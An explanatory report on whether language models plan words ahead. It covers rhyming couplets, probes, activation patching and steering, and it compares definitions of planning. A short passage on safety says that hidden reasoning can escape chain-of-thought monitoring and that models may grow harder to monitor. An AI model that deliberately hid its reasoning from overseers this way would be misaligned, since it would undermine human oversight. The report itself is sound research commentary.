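# What Should Count as Planning Inside a Next-Token Predictor

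## How a next-token predictor writes, and why its planning is disputed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Researchers call the network a next-token predictor because developers train it to predict which token comes next.

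Researchers have found information inside next-token predictors about words that appear in the text only several tokens later, although describing the models this way suggests that they represent only the next word. Some researchers call this planning, while others think much of it is a by-product of predicting the next token well. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "planning" should mean.

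One couplet illustrates most of the dispute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The line rhymes and makes sense, since rabbits eat carrots, but it doesn't show when the word "rabbit" entered the computation.

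### From a line of text to a probability

Most current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, picture a transformer as a row of columns, one for each token of the text. At the bottom of each column, the model turns the token into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The list then passes up through the layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones, and each layer adds something to it. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a hidden state has 768 numbers.

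Each layer has two main parts. A feedforward network works on every position separately. Attention brings in material from other positions, and no other part of the model does so. In simplified form, the result of attention at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all the earlier ones:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers that arrives at position j from the layer below. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. The model calculates them for each text by comparing position i with each earlier position, and a closer match gets a larger weight. In a real model, the lists first go through learned transformations, and many such sums run side by side. The sum stops at i, so position i receives no information from later tokens. Without that restriction, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

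At the top of the column, the model converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one trip up one column. In a standard transformer, it goes through the same number of layers whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard sum.

At the line break after "grab it,", the hidden state from the tenth layer, for example, is available to every later position from the eleventh layer upwards, so the column above "starving" can use it directly. That state does not change as the second line grows, because nothing later can affect it. Anything the model computed at the line break can therefore reach the end of the second line both through the words written in between and through the hidden states.

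### What training scores, and what sampling does

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over text that already exists. At every position they compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: if "rabbit" got a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, and if it got 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which all the positions share, to lower the sum

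L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

in which each term ℓᵢ measures only how well the model predicted the token right after position i. No term rewards a good second line, or preparation for one.

During pretraining the model's own choices have no consequences, either. Whatever token it favours, the next position holds the token that the original author wrote. A hidden state that carried "rabbit" at the line break would at this stage amount to a good guess about somebody else's poem. Only when the model generates text itself can such a guess help to bring the word about. (Chat models such as Claude also go through later stages of training that can score whole replies, which complicates the picture.)

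To generate text, software uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. It may sample from them at random or always take the most likely token, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the carrot couplet. Either way, the model cannot change a token once it has been chosen. After "His hunger was like a starving", for example, it cannot go back and replace "starving" with a word that would make the rhyme easier.

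### Two ways to finish the couplet

On one account, the model improvises. It picks each word ("His", then "hunger", then "was") to fit the words before it, and the rhyme has no effect until the last word. That word must rhyme with "grab it" and name something that could be starving. "Rabbit" does both, and the earlier "carrot" makes it even more likely.

According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to see two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, that came together at the end of the line.

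In the rival account, the model chooses "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes "His". It then chooses the words in between to lead to "rabbit", such as "like a starving", which an animal's name can follow. The team came to favour this account for the couplet because changing the model's internal representation of "rabbit" at the line break changed how the line ended.

Both accounts produce the same seven words, so reading the poem can't show which is correct. A high rate of good rhymes is also weak evidence of planning. A model trained on a lot of verse will have learned the kinds of phrase that tend to come before a rhyme, and these often leave room for a suitable word even if the model hadn't represented one in advance. In a mixed case, the hidden state at the line break might encode only the sound the line has to end on, and the model would select the word later.

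### Four tools for looking inside

Since the text cannot decide the matter, researchers turn to the hidden states. Four tools come up again and again in this work.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from another model's hidden states. For couplets, they might collect the hidden state at the line break from thousands of poems and train a probe to predict the last word of the second line. If it succeeds, the state contains information from which the word can be guessed, but the probe may be doing the guessing. A probe that can detect "carrot" and "grab it" in the hidden state may learn for itself that "rabbit" is likely, even if the language model never made that connection. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) warn of this problem in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and note that a probe's score may mean little without a sensible baseline for comparison.

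A feature is a direction in the hidden states that stands for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or the state of Texas. Researchers need an auxiliary network to find features because the model's individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues trained such a network with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled features by looking at the passages that activated them. The auxiliary network only approximates the real model, and the team judged that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Labelling a feature also doesn't establish its role. A "rabbit" feature that is active just after a line about a carrot could be a plan or an association.

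Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a hidden state contains. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the output changes to match. In the carrot example, they could take the state at the line break from a poem whose first line ends in "home", put it into the carrot poem, and see whether the second line now ends in "foam" or "roam". Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a geography question, exchanging a few features instead of a whole hidden state. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the team switched off the features for Texas and switched on the features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had merely memorised that "Austin" follows "Dallas",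 the exchange should have made no difference.

In steering, which needs no second run, researchers add a direction to a hidden state to strengthen a concept, or subtract it to weaken the concept, and let the model continue. In some versions of the capitals experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the new concept more strongly than in others before the answer changed, mostly where the replacement was not a US state. Strong enough steering may make the model write a word even if it would never have used that direction in its ordinary computation. A steering result is therefore more convincing when the steering is modest and has no effect at other positions.

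### By design or by accident

These tools address a puzzle that arises from a mismatch between how developers score the model and how it is built. Each term of the loss concerns only the next token. But the hidden states that produce the prediction remain available to every later position, and later positions use them. A hidden state may therefore contain information about the future for either of two reasons, and Wu and colleagues named both.

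Wu and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will be useful later, even though it is of no use for the present prediction. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to help at later positions. Wu and colleagues put the words "deliberately" and "unintentionally" in quotation marks when they explain the difference, rightly, because neither hypothesis requires the model to have intentions. The hypotheses differ in what training has shaped the computation to do.

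At the line break of the carrot poem, the model's immediate task is to predict "His". It helps to represent that the text is a couplet, that a hungry "he" has grabbed a carrot, and perhaps that the tone is comic. The same information also makes "rabbit" easier to predict seven tokens later, and a probe might well find "rabbit" at the line break for this reason, which would be a case of breadcrumbs. If the model also represents "rabbit" at the line break in a way that does nothing to improve the prediction of "His", breadcrumbs can't explain that representation, and pre-caching is the natural alternative. Training could produce pre-caching because the loss at a later token can also adjust what the model computes at earlier positions.

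This report uses "lookahead" as a neutral term for any computation at one position that concerns tokens after the next one, whether it arose by design or by accident and whether or not it steers what the model writes. How much lookahead counts as planning is unsettled, even among people who have worked together. Emmanuel Ameisen was one of the researchers on the carrot couplet. A year later, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) wrote in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the extent to which language models plan without putting a plan into words is unknown.

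### Why unwritten planning matters for safety

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical interest in the answer. One of their main ways of supervising a capable model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, recommends research into monitoring chains of thought because an overseer can search this reasoning for an intent to misbehave.

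 The same authors warn that the method lets some misbehaviour through and that it may not last.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the most advanced models cannot solve a complex problem in a single forward pass, so they write down intermediate results and read them back in. A model does not have to write down what it can work out in its hidden states. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this point with rhyming couplets, where an internal representation of a future word could shape the text without being detectable by any test that examines only the model's output. A hidden choice of rhyme is harmless, but researchers can use it to check their tools against a known answer, the word at the end of the line.

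Models can do more and more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. One such change may already be in use. Hashim relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model passes its computation through a loop of layers, which allows more work per token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but replied that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

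Reasoning without written steps does not by itself count as planning in the sense that matters for the couplet. A model might work out a sum in one forward pass and write the answer as its next token, without looking ahead. To show that a model plans, researchers have to find information about a later word in its hidden states and then establish what effect it has.

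## Choosing a definition of planning before running a test

How large an effect counts as evidence of planning depends on what researchers mean by planning. Two groups have studied how Qwen3, a family of openly released models, completes rhyming couplets, and they reached different conclusions. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported planning in all the models they tested, from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that even the larger models they examined adapted the middle of a line to its rhyme. The two groups used different experiments and different standards for planning, so readers need to know which standard each group used to interpret its result.

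Hanna and Ameisen offer three small cases that help to separate the definitions:

- A model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.
- A model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin".
- A model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant".

In the first case, each number follows from the one before, so the model has nothing to prepare. In the second, the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was called. In the third, the article depends on the noun. "An" suits "accountant" but not "bookkeeper", so the model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article.

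### A later word that a probe can read early

The weakest criterion concerns only what a hidden state contains. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the hidden state at position t is enough to anticipate the tokens at position t + 2 and beyond, but they did not describe this as planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They train a probe to predict some attribute of the whole reply from the prompt's hidden states, which the model computes before it writes any of the reply. Their rule is: "If probing yields non-trivial predictions, we conclude that the LLM exhibits *response planning*."

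The attributes include the length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that will appear in a story, and whether the answer to a hard question will be correct. Dong and colleagues exclude any attribute that the first token of the reply already reveals.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could probably predict many later numbers from the hidden states of the counting model, which doesn't need to plan. The first-token rule handles that example because the first number determines all the others. But a probe's success may still come from its own inference rather than from a plan in the model. For instance, it could predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly from the question's difficulty alone.

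*Where's the Plan?* uses a somewhat stricter definition. A position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme word "substantially better at position i than at other positions". The counting model would probably not meet this definition, because each number becomes steadily easier to predict as it gets closer and no earlier position stands out.

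Passing this test is compatible with planning but doesn't prove it, because a representation can pass without affecting any later computation. The paper gives passive accumulation through attention as a rival explanation. The line-break token may attend strongly to the rhyme word at the end of the first line and pick up its sound, even if no later computation uses the sound information at that position.

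### Preparation that is no use for the present word

Pre-caching can also serve as the criterion. Wu and colleagues treat it as a property of an architecture and a dataset together, so finding it does not show that a model planned any particular line.

This criterion doesn't fit neatly on a scale from weak to strong. A representation of "Austin" at "Texas" is a good candidate for pre-caching because it doesn't help predict the next word, "is". If the model represents "accountant" at "is", that representation helps predict "an" immediately and the noun afterwards, so it is a case of breadcrumbs and a poor candidate for pre-caching. Yet Hanna and Ameisen regard this case as planning, and they point out that some earlier work, including Wu and colleagues', looks instead for representations that don't help with the next token.

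The two criteria can agree over longer distances. In the carrot couplet, a representation of "rabbit" at the line break might not help predict "His" but still influence the choice of "like" three words later. It would then be both pre-cached and part of a plan.

### Causing the later word, and fitting earlier words to it

Hanna and Ameisen start from an ordinary sense of planning, in which one reasons about which actions will achieve a goal and in what order. Most earlier work on language models, they argue, looked inside the model for a goal and not for any reasoning towards it. They therefore require a representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions:

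1. **Forward planning.** The representation "causes it to output the specific token or concept" at least two tokens ahead.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation "causes it to output a context that licenses said token or concept".

Licensing a word means making it fit, as "an" does for "accountant". A model that meets both conditions does what they call latent planning.

The Texas sentence meets the first condition if switching off a representation of "Austin" at "Texas" stops the model from writing "Austin", since this shows that the representation helped cause the word. The sentence almost certainly fails the second condition, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. The accountant sentence meets both if the representation of the noun helps cause the noun and also makes "an" more likely.

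If the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into pieces, then it hasn't planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with a similar task in which the model must choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left". The model is much less likely to store that whole phrase as one unit.

Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define them differently. Forward planning means creating representations that "encode properties of goal token(s) at later positions", and backward planning means using those representations to generate the words in between. Only their further notion of successful planning adds a causal requirement. The representations must help produce the goal word, and the words in between must "increase the likelihood of goal token(s)".

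"Forward planning" is thus a weaker claim in their paper than in Hanna and Ameisen's. Read literally, it might even cover the counting model, whose hidden states presumably encode that the later numbers will be even. But separating backward planning from success, as they do, is useful because a plan may change the middle of a line without making the line lead up to the planned word.

They also call planning implicit when the plan is in the hidden states and explicit when the model writes it out. Only implicit planning is relevant here.

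*Where's the Plan?* calls its stricter notion of planning a "causally active planning site". A position and layer qualify if patching in activations from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output substantially towards that rhyme. The definition sets no condition on the words between that position and the rhyme.

But a whole hidden state also carries the word at its own position. If researchers replace an early-layer state at "Texas" with the corresponding state at "California", the change is close to editing the prompt, and the model might well write "Sacramento" even if it had not yet represented any capital. Replacing the state at the last number could redirect the counting model in the same way. The test is more informative at a line break, which has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

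Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, work with individual features and combine two criteria.

The first is future-token encoding. To check for it, researchers convert a feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the same way the model converts its last hidden state. The feature encodes a future token if that token's score is among the K highest.

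The second is precursor influence, which they test by steering against the feature at an earlier position. The feature has precursor influence if this steering changes the token the model is about to write, changes at least one token between that one and the future token, and removes the future token from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. One that encodes the later word but affects the output only immediately before that word counts as improvisation, and one that encodes no future token counts as neither. Nainani and colleagues also use a fourth label, "can't say", for cases where the future word already appears in the prompt or where steering produces nonsense. This label is sensible because a yes-or-no test would have to classify these cases one way or the other.

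Taken literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition excludes the accountant sentence. If the model is about to write "an" and the future token is "accountant", no token lies between them that could change. They do not present their definitions as complete, and they list the idea that planning affects intermediate tokens as a working assumption. In another respect, their definition is more lenient than Hanna and Ameisen's, because it requires only that the intermediate words change, not that they suit the planned word.

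### Holding several continuations and comparing them

A model that represents only a single future can meet all the definitions so far. Lindsey and colleagues thought the carrot couplet showed more. They saw a signature of planning in how the model was "not simply predicting its own future output, but rather considering multiple alternatives", in this case "rabbit" and "habit". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes good planners in general as "forward-looking", meaning that their present computation serves longer-term objectives, and "branch-aware", meaning that they keep several plausible futures open and compare them before committing to one.

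A model can represent alternatives without comparing them. A next-token predictor always spreads probability over many tokens, so a hidden state that contains both "rabbit" and "habit" may only reflect uncertainty about which will come. The model would count as comparing them only if some further computation used both and favoured one.

This distinction is clearer in research on games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero from a single view of the board. They found look-ahead along one line of play and reserved the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that the same network considers more than one sequence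 of moves.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set the strictest standard. They studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier definitions generally required an explicit model of the environment, which their network lacks. Their definition instead has three requirements: the agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

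To meet this standard in the carrot couplet, a model would have to represent one line that leads to "rabbit" and another that leads to "habit", evaluate both, and choose its next words accordingly. Evidence that it represents both words at the line break would show that it meets only part of the standard.

### The three cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the three cases, on the assumption that the counting model only adds two to the last number, the second model represents "Austin" at "Texas" and later uses it, and the third represents "accountant" at "is" and uses it to choose "an".

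| Definition | 0, 2, 4, 6 | Texas is Austin | an accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode a later word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning-compatible representation | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pre-caching | No | Probably | No |
| Causally active planning site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward planning, if encoding the later word is enough | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Forward planning, if the representation must cause the later word | No | Yes | Yes |
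| Forward and backward planning together | No | No | Yes |
| Future-token encoding with precursor influence | No | No | No |
| Several continuations held | No | No | Only if the model also represents other nouns |
| Consequences of continuations compared | No | No | Only if it also evaluates those nouns |

The two "unclear" entries arise because the sentences are so short. Only one position separates "Texas" from "Austin", which leaves little to compare.

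Only the combination of forward and backward planning singles out the accountant sentence. This is some reason to prefer that definition, although Hanna and Ameisen chose the examples to illustrate it. The table also shows that a causal experiment isn't automatically stricter than a probe, since replacing a whole hidden state can produce a positive result in all three cases, including the one where there is nothing to plan.

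### Distance, detail, alternatives and storage

Definitions can also differ on matters that the table doesn't capture, and two results may both count as planning while describing quite different abilities.

Distance is one such matter. "Accountant" is two tokens ahead of "is". In the couplets of *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, and the attributes Dong and colleagues studied concern an entire reply. Distance alone is poor evidence of planning, because we can predict the counting model's output any number of tokens ahead.

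Definitions also differ in how specific a plan must be. A model might represent roughly how long its answer will be, the sound on which a line must end, or one particular word. Suppose it fixes the sound "-ight" at the line break but picks "light" only just before writing it. Maar and colleagues would call this forward planning, since they study families of rhyming words. Hanna and Ameisen could also count it, because they allow the plan to be a "concept" as well as a token. Under future-token encoding, the result would depend on whether the direction for the sound ranks "light" among its top words.

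The number of alternatives a model represents is separate from how specific they are and how far ahead they lie. A model could represent two exact words for the position after next, or a single vague theme for the next page.

Definitions also tend to leave open whether the model stores a plan once or recomputes it at every token. In the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" planning features active only at the line break, so later positions would have to get the plan from there. A different model might recompute "rabbit" from the first line at each new word. It could fit its words to the rhyme just as well, but several of the tests would fail to detect its plan. Steering at one position might have no lasting effect, because the next position would restore the plan. A probe would find the word at every position, but the definition of a planning-compatible representation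 requires one position to stand out. A negative result from these tests may therefore mean only that the plan isn't stored in one place.

### Whether constant time per token rules out planning

Some researchers doubt that any of this counts as planning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They come from automated planning, where a planner has a model of what each action requires and changes, and must find a sequence of actions that can be carried out and reaches the goal. By this standard, a plausible list of steps for organizing a wedding is a plan only if the steps can be carried out in order and would result in the wedding.

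Kambhampati and colleagues illustrate the argument with the question of whether a given theorem follows from a given set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that some procedure will always confirm a yes eventually, but no such procedure is sure to stop when the answer is no. Working out the answer may therefore take any length of time, while a language model does the same amount of computation before it begins its yes or no, however hard the question is. They anticipate the objection that the model could reason in writing first, and reply that this changes the original prompt or training.

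The benchmark scores in their paper come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries and tell us little about current models, but the argument from constant time doesn't depend on them. It is sound as far as it goes. A fixed number of layers can't solve problems of unlimited difficulty before the next token. (Attention does have more positions to read as a text grows, so the total work per token is not strictly constant, but the number of successive steps is.)

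Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies to implicit planning but reply that planning need not be so ambitious. People are generally poor planners, yet they still plan ahead when they speak. Models could likewise rely on simple heuristics, which may be enough for rhyme, since much simpler programs have produced passable verse. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people predict upcoming words and sometimes whole sentences.

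The comparison with speakers shows that modest planning can count as planning, but it isn't evidence that models do it. Leela is more direct evidence against the broad form of the objection. The network has 15 layers and makes one pass for each board, and Jenner and colleagues found that its representations of a move two turns ahead affected the move it chose. Some lookahead is therefore possible with a fixed amount of computation. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming needs only a few successive steps, but comparing many long continuations by their consequences needs far more, so the limit on steps becomes a serious constraint.

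## Testing whether later words can be read from hidden states

A language model with a fixed number of layers can do some lookahead, but it may not actually do so. The simplest check is to train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict words the model has not yet written. Probes have generally done better than chance at predicting single tokens, whole paragraphs and attributes of whole answers. How strongly these results support lookahead depends on what else could explain them.

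### Training a probe and judging its score

Suppose researchers want to know whether the hidden state at position t contains information about the token k places later. They proceed in four steps:

1. They run the language model over many texts. At each chosen position they save the hidden state hₜ from one layer, together with the token k places later. That token can come from the original text or from the model's own continuation, which is the better choice if the question is what the model is going to write.
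2. They train the probe. In its simplest form it multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned weights, Wₖ, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities: p = softmax(Wₖhₜ). Training changes the probe's weights and leaves the language model alone.
3. They test the probe on new texts and count how often its top-ranked token is right.
4. They repeat the procedure for other layers and other values of k, because each combination needs its own probe.

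A probe accuracy of 25% means little without a baseline. The lowest baseline uses only word frequencies. If one token in twenty is "the", a probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers "the" will be right 5% of the time.

Two-word statistics provide a baseline that is harder for a probe to beat. The hidden state at t must contain information about the next token, since the model is about to predict it. If that token is "New", a probe can guess that "York" follows because the two words often occur together, even if the model hasn't represented "York".

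Over longer distances, the prompt alone may be enough to predict a later word. A story that opens beside a pond is likely to mention a duck, and a probe can learn this from the word "pond". Researchers can check for this by training a similar probe on the words of the prompt, without the language model's hidden states. If that probe does just as well, the first probe's success gives no reason to think the model had represented the word "duck" in advance.

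For rhymes, a further comparison is to run the same probe on ordinary prose with lines of similar length, which shows how well it predicts the last word of a line when nothing has to rhyme. If the scores on verse and prose are similar, the probe has probably picked up general predictability rather than preparation for a rhyme.

### Two to four tokens ahead

Pal and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on GPT-J-6B, an openly released model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They trained linear probes to predict GPT-J's own most likely continuation, up to four tokens ahead. The probes were trained on 100,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset, and tested on 1,000 more. To simplify the analysis, the team used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which biases the sample towards predictable text.

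The linear probes at layer 14, in the middle of the model, correctly predicted the token two places ahead about 25% of the time. Predictions based on counts of which token follows which in 900,000 documents were right 20.1% of the time.

A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a less direct form, so Pal and colleagues also used GPT-J to decode its own hidden states. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" to the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether GPT-J still favoured the original continuation. With ready-made prompts, this was about as accurate at layer 14 as predicting from two-word statistics. When they optimised a prompt of ten artificial tokens for the task, accuracy rose above 48%.

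This figure is hard to interpret because the predictions could draw on real tokens as well as the copied state. To test for "York", the team put the copied state into the new prompt and then added "New", the token that GPT-J had produced. A complete language model therefore had the word before the target as input. Two-word statistics are a fair baseline for the token two places ahead, but at three and four places the model was given two or three real tokens, and the paper has no comparable baseline. Running the optimised prompt with the same real tokens but without the copied state would show how much the state contributed.

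Accuracy also depended on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The method recovered the following token in 26% of cases when GPT-J gave the next token a probability below 30%, and in 95% when that probability was above 90%. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest that users can judge when to trust the method by checking the model's confidence. But we would see the same pattern if many of the successes came from stock phrases. In one of their own examples, the hidden state at the end of "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future".

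Familiar names can't explain all of this accuracy, though. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four places ahead, which is similar to the overall figures or slightly lower. Later tokens were also easiest to read from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. This suggests that the information about later tokens is more than a by-product of the final scores for the next token.

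### Attributes of an answer before its first word

Dong and colleagues looked much further ahead, at attributes of entire replies. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned for chat. Each model wrote its most likely reply to every prompt, and the team labelled the reply with an attribute, such as its length or the animal in it. They used small neural networks as probes and chose the best layer and size for each task.

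For the chat versions, the predicted lengths and numbers of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the real ones, and for the base versions the correlations were weaker. On tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as the animal or the multiple-choice answer, the probes did better than random guessing for both versions. Results were better for larger models than for smaller ones from the same family.

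Two checks make these results more convincing. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as a different collection of maths problems, were less accurate but still beat the baseline, so they had learned more than the quirks of a single dataset. The probes also stopped improving at fewer than 128 hidden units, which makes it less likely that they were doing complicated computation themselves rather than reading information already in the hidden states.

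Neither check rules out that the probes relied on the question's difficulty. Random guessing is too weak a baseline here, and a probe trained on the words of the prompt would be a much better one.

In the multiple-choice task, one question is about where Sammy might go to find people, and the options include "populated areas". A model may well work out the answer as it reads the question, before it writes the explanation the prompt requires. This would be real lookahead, but it wouldn't show that the early answer shaped the explanation.

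Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for the animal and for answer correctness at later points in the reply. Accuracy began high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with an overview, then writing more locally, word by word, and then forming a clearer picture as the context builds up. The model may instead represent the same information differently in the middle of a reply. The team had trained the probes on the prompt's hidden states, and a probe may fail when the representation changes.

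Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their replies before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better. The team infers that the hidden states contain more information about the reply than the models can report. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from many examples of a model's reply lengths, while the model had at most a few examples in its prompt.

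Whether any of this information influences the reply is a question that Dong and colleagues leave to later work.

### What the next paragraph will be about

Paragraphs lie between these two scales. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) found in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* that copying the hidden states at a blank line into another run transferred significant information about the paragraph that followed. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) then measured how much in *ParaScopes*. They count a model as planning at a given scale if a decoder can recover content of that scale before the model writes it. They also warn that a complex probe may infer plans that aren't there, and that a failed probe doesn't prove there is no plan.

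They mainly studied Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They collected its hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs it had written and decoded them in two ways. In the first, they copied the states into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue writing. In the second, they trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and a separate program turned that summary back into text.

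Their baseline is more demanding than random guessing. They gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph, with no other context, and let it continue. This shows how much of the paragraph the model can infer from those tokens alone. The table gives the average similarity between each reconstruction and the real paragraph, as measured by a model that compares meanings.

| What the reconstruction was based on | Similarity to the real paragraph |
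|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states through a trained linear map | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at a blank line thus revealed about as much about the next paragraph as its first five tokens. Like an opening such as "Simple Recipe for an", they mostly revealed the subject, so the result doesn't mean that the model had already chosen five tokens. The linear map led to a related subject or better in 76% of cases, but to moderately detailed agreement in only 3%. When the states were copied instead, the figures were 43% and 15%.

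The results for whole documents were weaker. A linear map from the hidden states at the end of the prompt recovered an at least moderately similar subject in 54% of cases, and at least minimal detail in only 24%. Since the prompts described what to write about, broadly matching the subject is weak evidence that the model had an outline.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next topic appears in the hidden states. They had Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, write one paragraph on each of two topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They copied hidden states from positions around the blank line between the paragraphs into an empty prompt, then compared the output with the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 for hidden states from before the blank line, 0.48 for those at the blank line and 0.65 for those after it.

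They conclude that the model mostly focuses on the paragraph it is currently writing. The prompt had named both topics, so the model could look up the second one when needed and did not have to carry it through the first paragraph. But the method may also miss a plan, because a model that continues from a state in the middle of a paragraph will tend to continue that paragraph, even if the state also contains the next topic.

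In the earlier post on the project, also called *ParaScopes* (2025), Pochinkov calls the evidence for explicit planning in the 3B model weak. Pochinkov finds stronger support for "implicit steering", in which a model follows well-learned patterns from one step to the next without representing where the text should end up.

### Replacing the states that predicted the animal

A probe's success is more interesting if changing the hidden state also changes the later word. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with the animal in a story, one of the attributes from Dong and colleagues.

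They took the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories and asked each model to continue with one sentence that introduces a new animal character. They recorded the animal and kept only the stories where it was one of the four most common, which usually left 600 or more. Then they trained a small probe to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They tested the Qwen3 models and Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used.

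The probes worked well on some of the models, as measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed animals and false alarms. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. Probes on Llama-3 8B scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first, and those on Qwen3 8B and 32B came close to 0.6. Probes on the other models stayed below 0.5.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At every layer, they replaced the hidden states at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, then let the model write. This guaranteed that the reply would begin with the other story's first word. All later positions could read the replaced states through attention, so if those states determined the animal, the model should have introduced the other story's animal.

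It did so in under 10% of cases in every model tested. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. (The team left out Qwen3 32B because their software didn't support it.)

They caution that the low figures for Qwen3 may not carry over fully to the models in the original study, because Llama-3 8B, the only model they shared with Dong and colleagues, responded to the replacement more than the others did. The test also replaced the state at only one position, so a model might have chosen an animal earlier in the prompt and read it from there. The result is therefore evidence against a plan in the state that the probe used, but it doesn't rule out one stored elsewhere.

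Hanna and Ameisen have a separate reason to doubt that the models planned the animal. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many other animals could be small and curious, so even if the model had represented the fox early, nothing in the sentence suggests that it used that representation to choose the earlier words.

### How decoding can succeed without a plan

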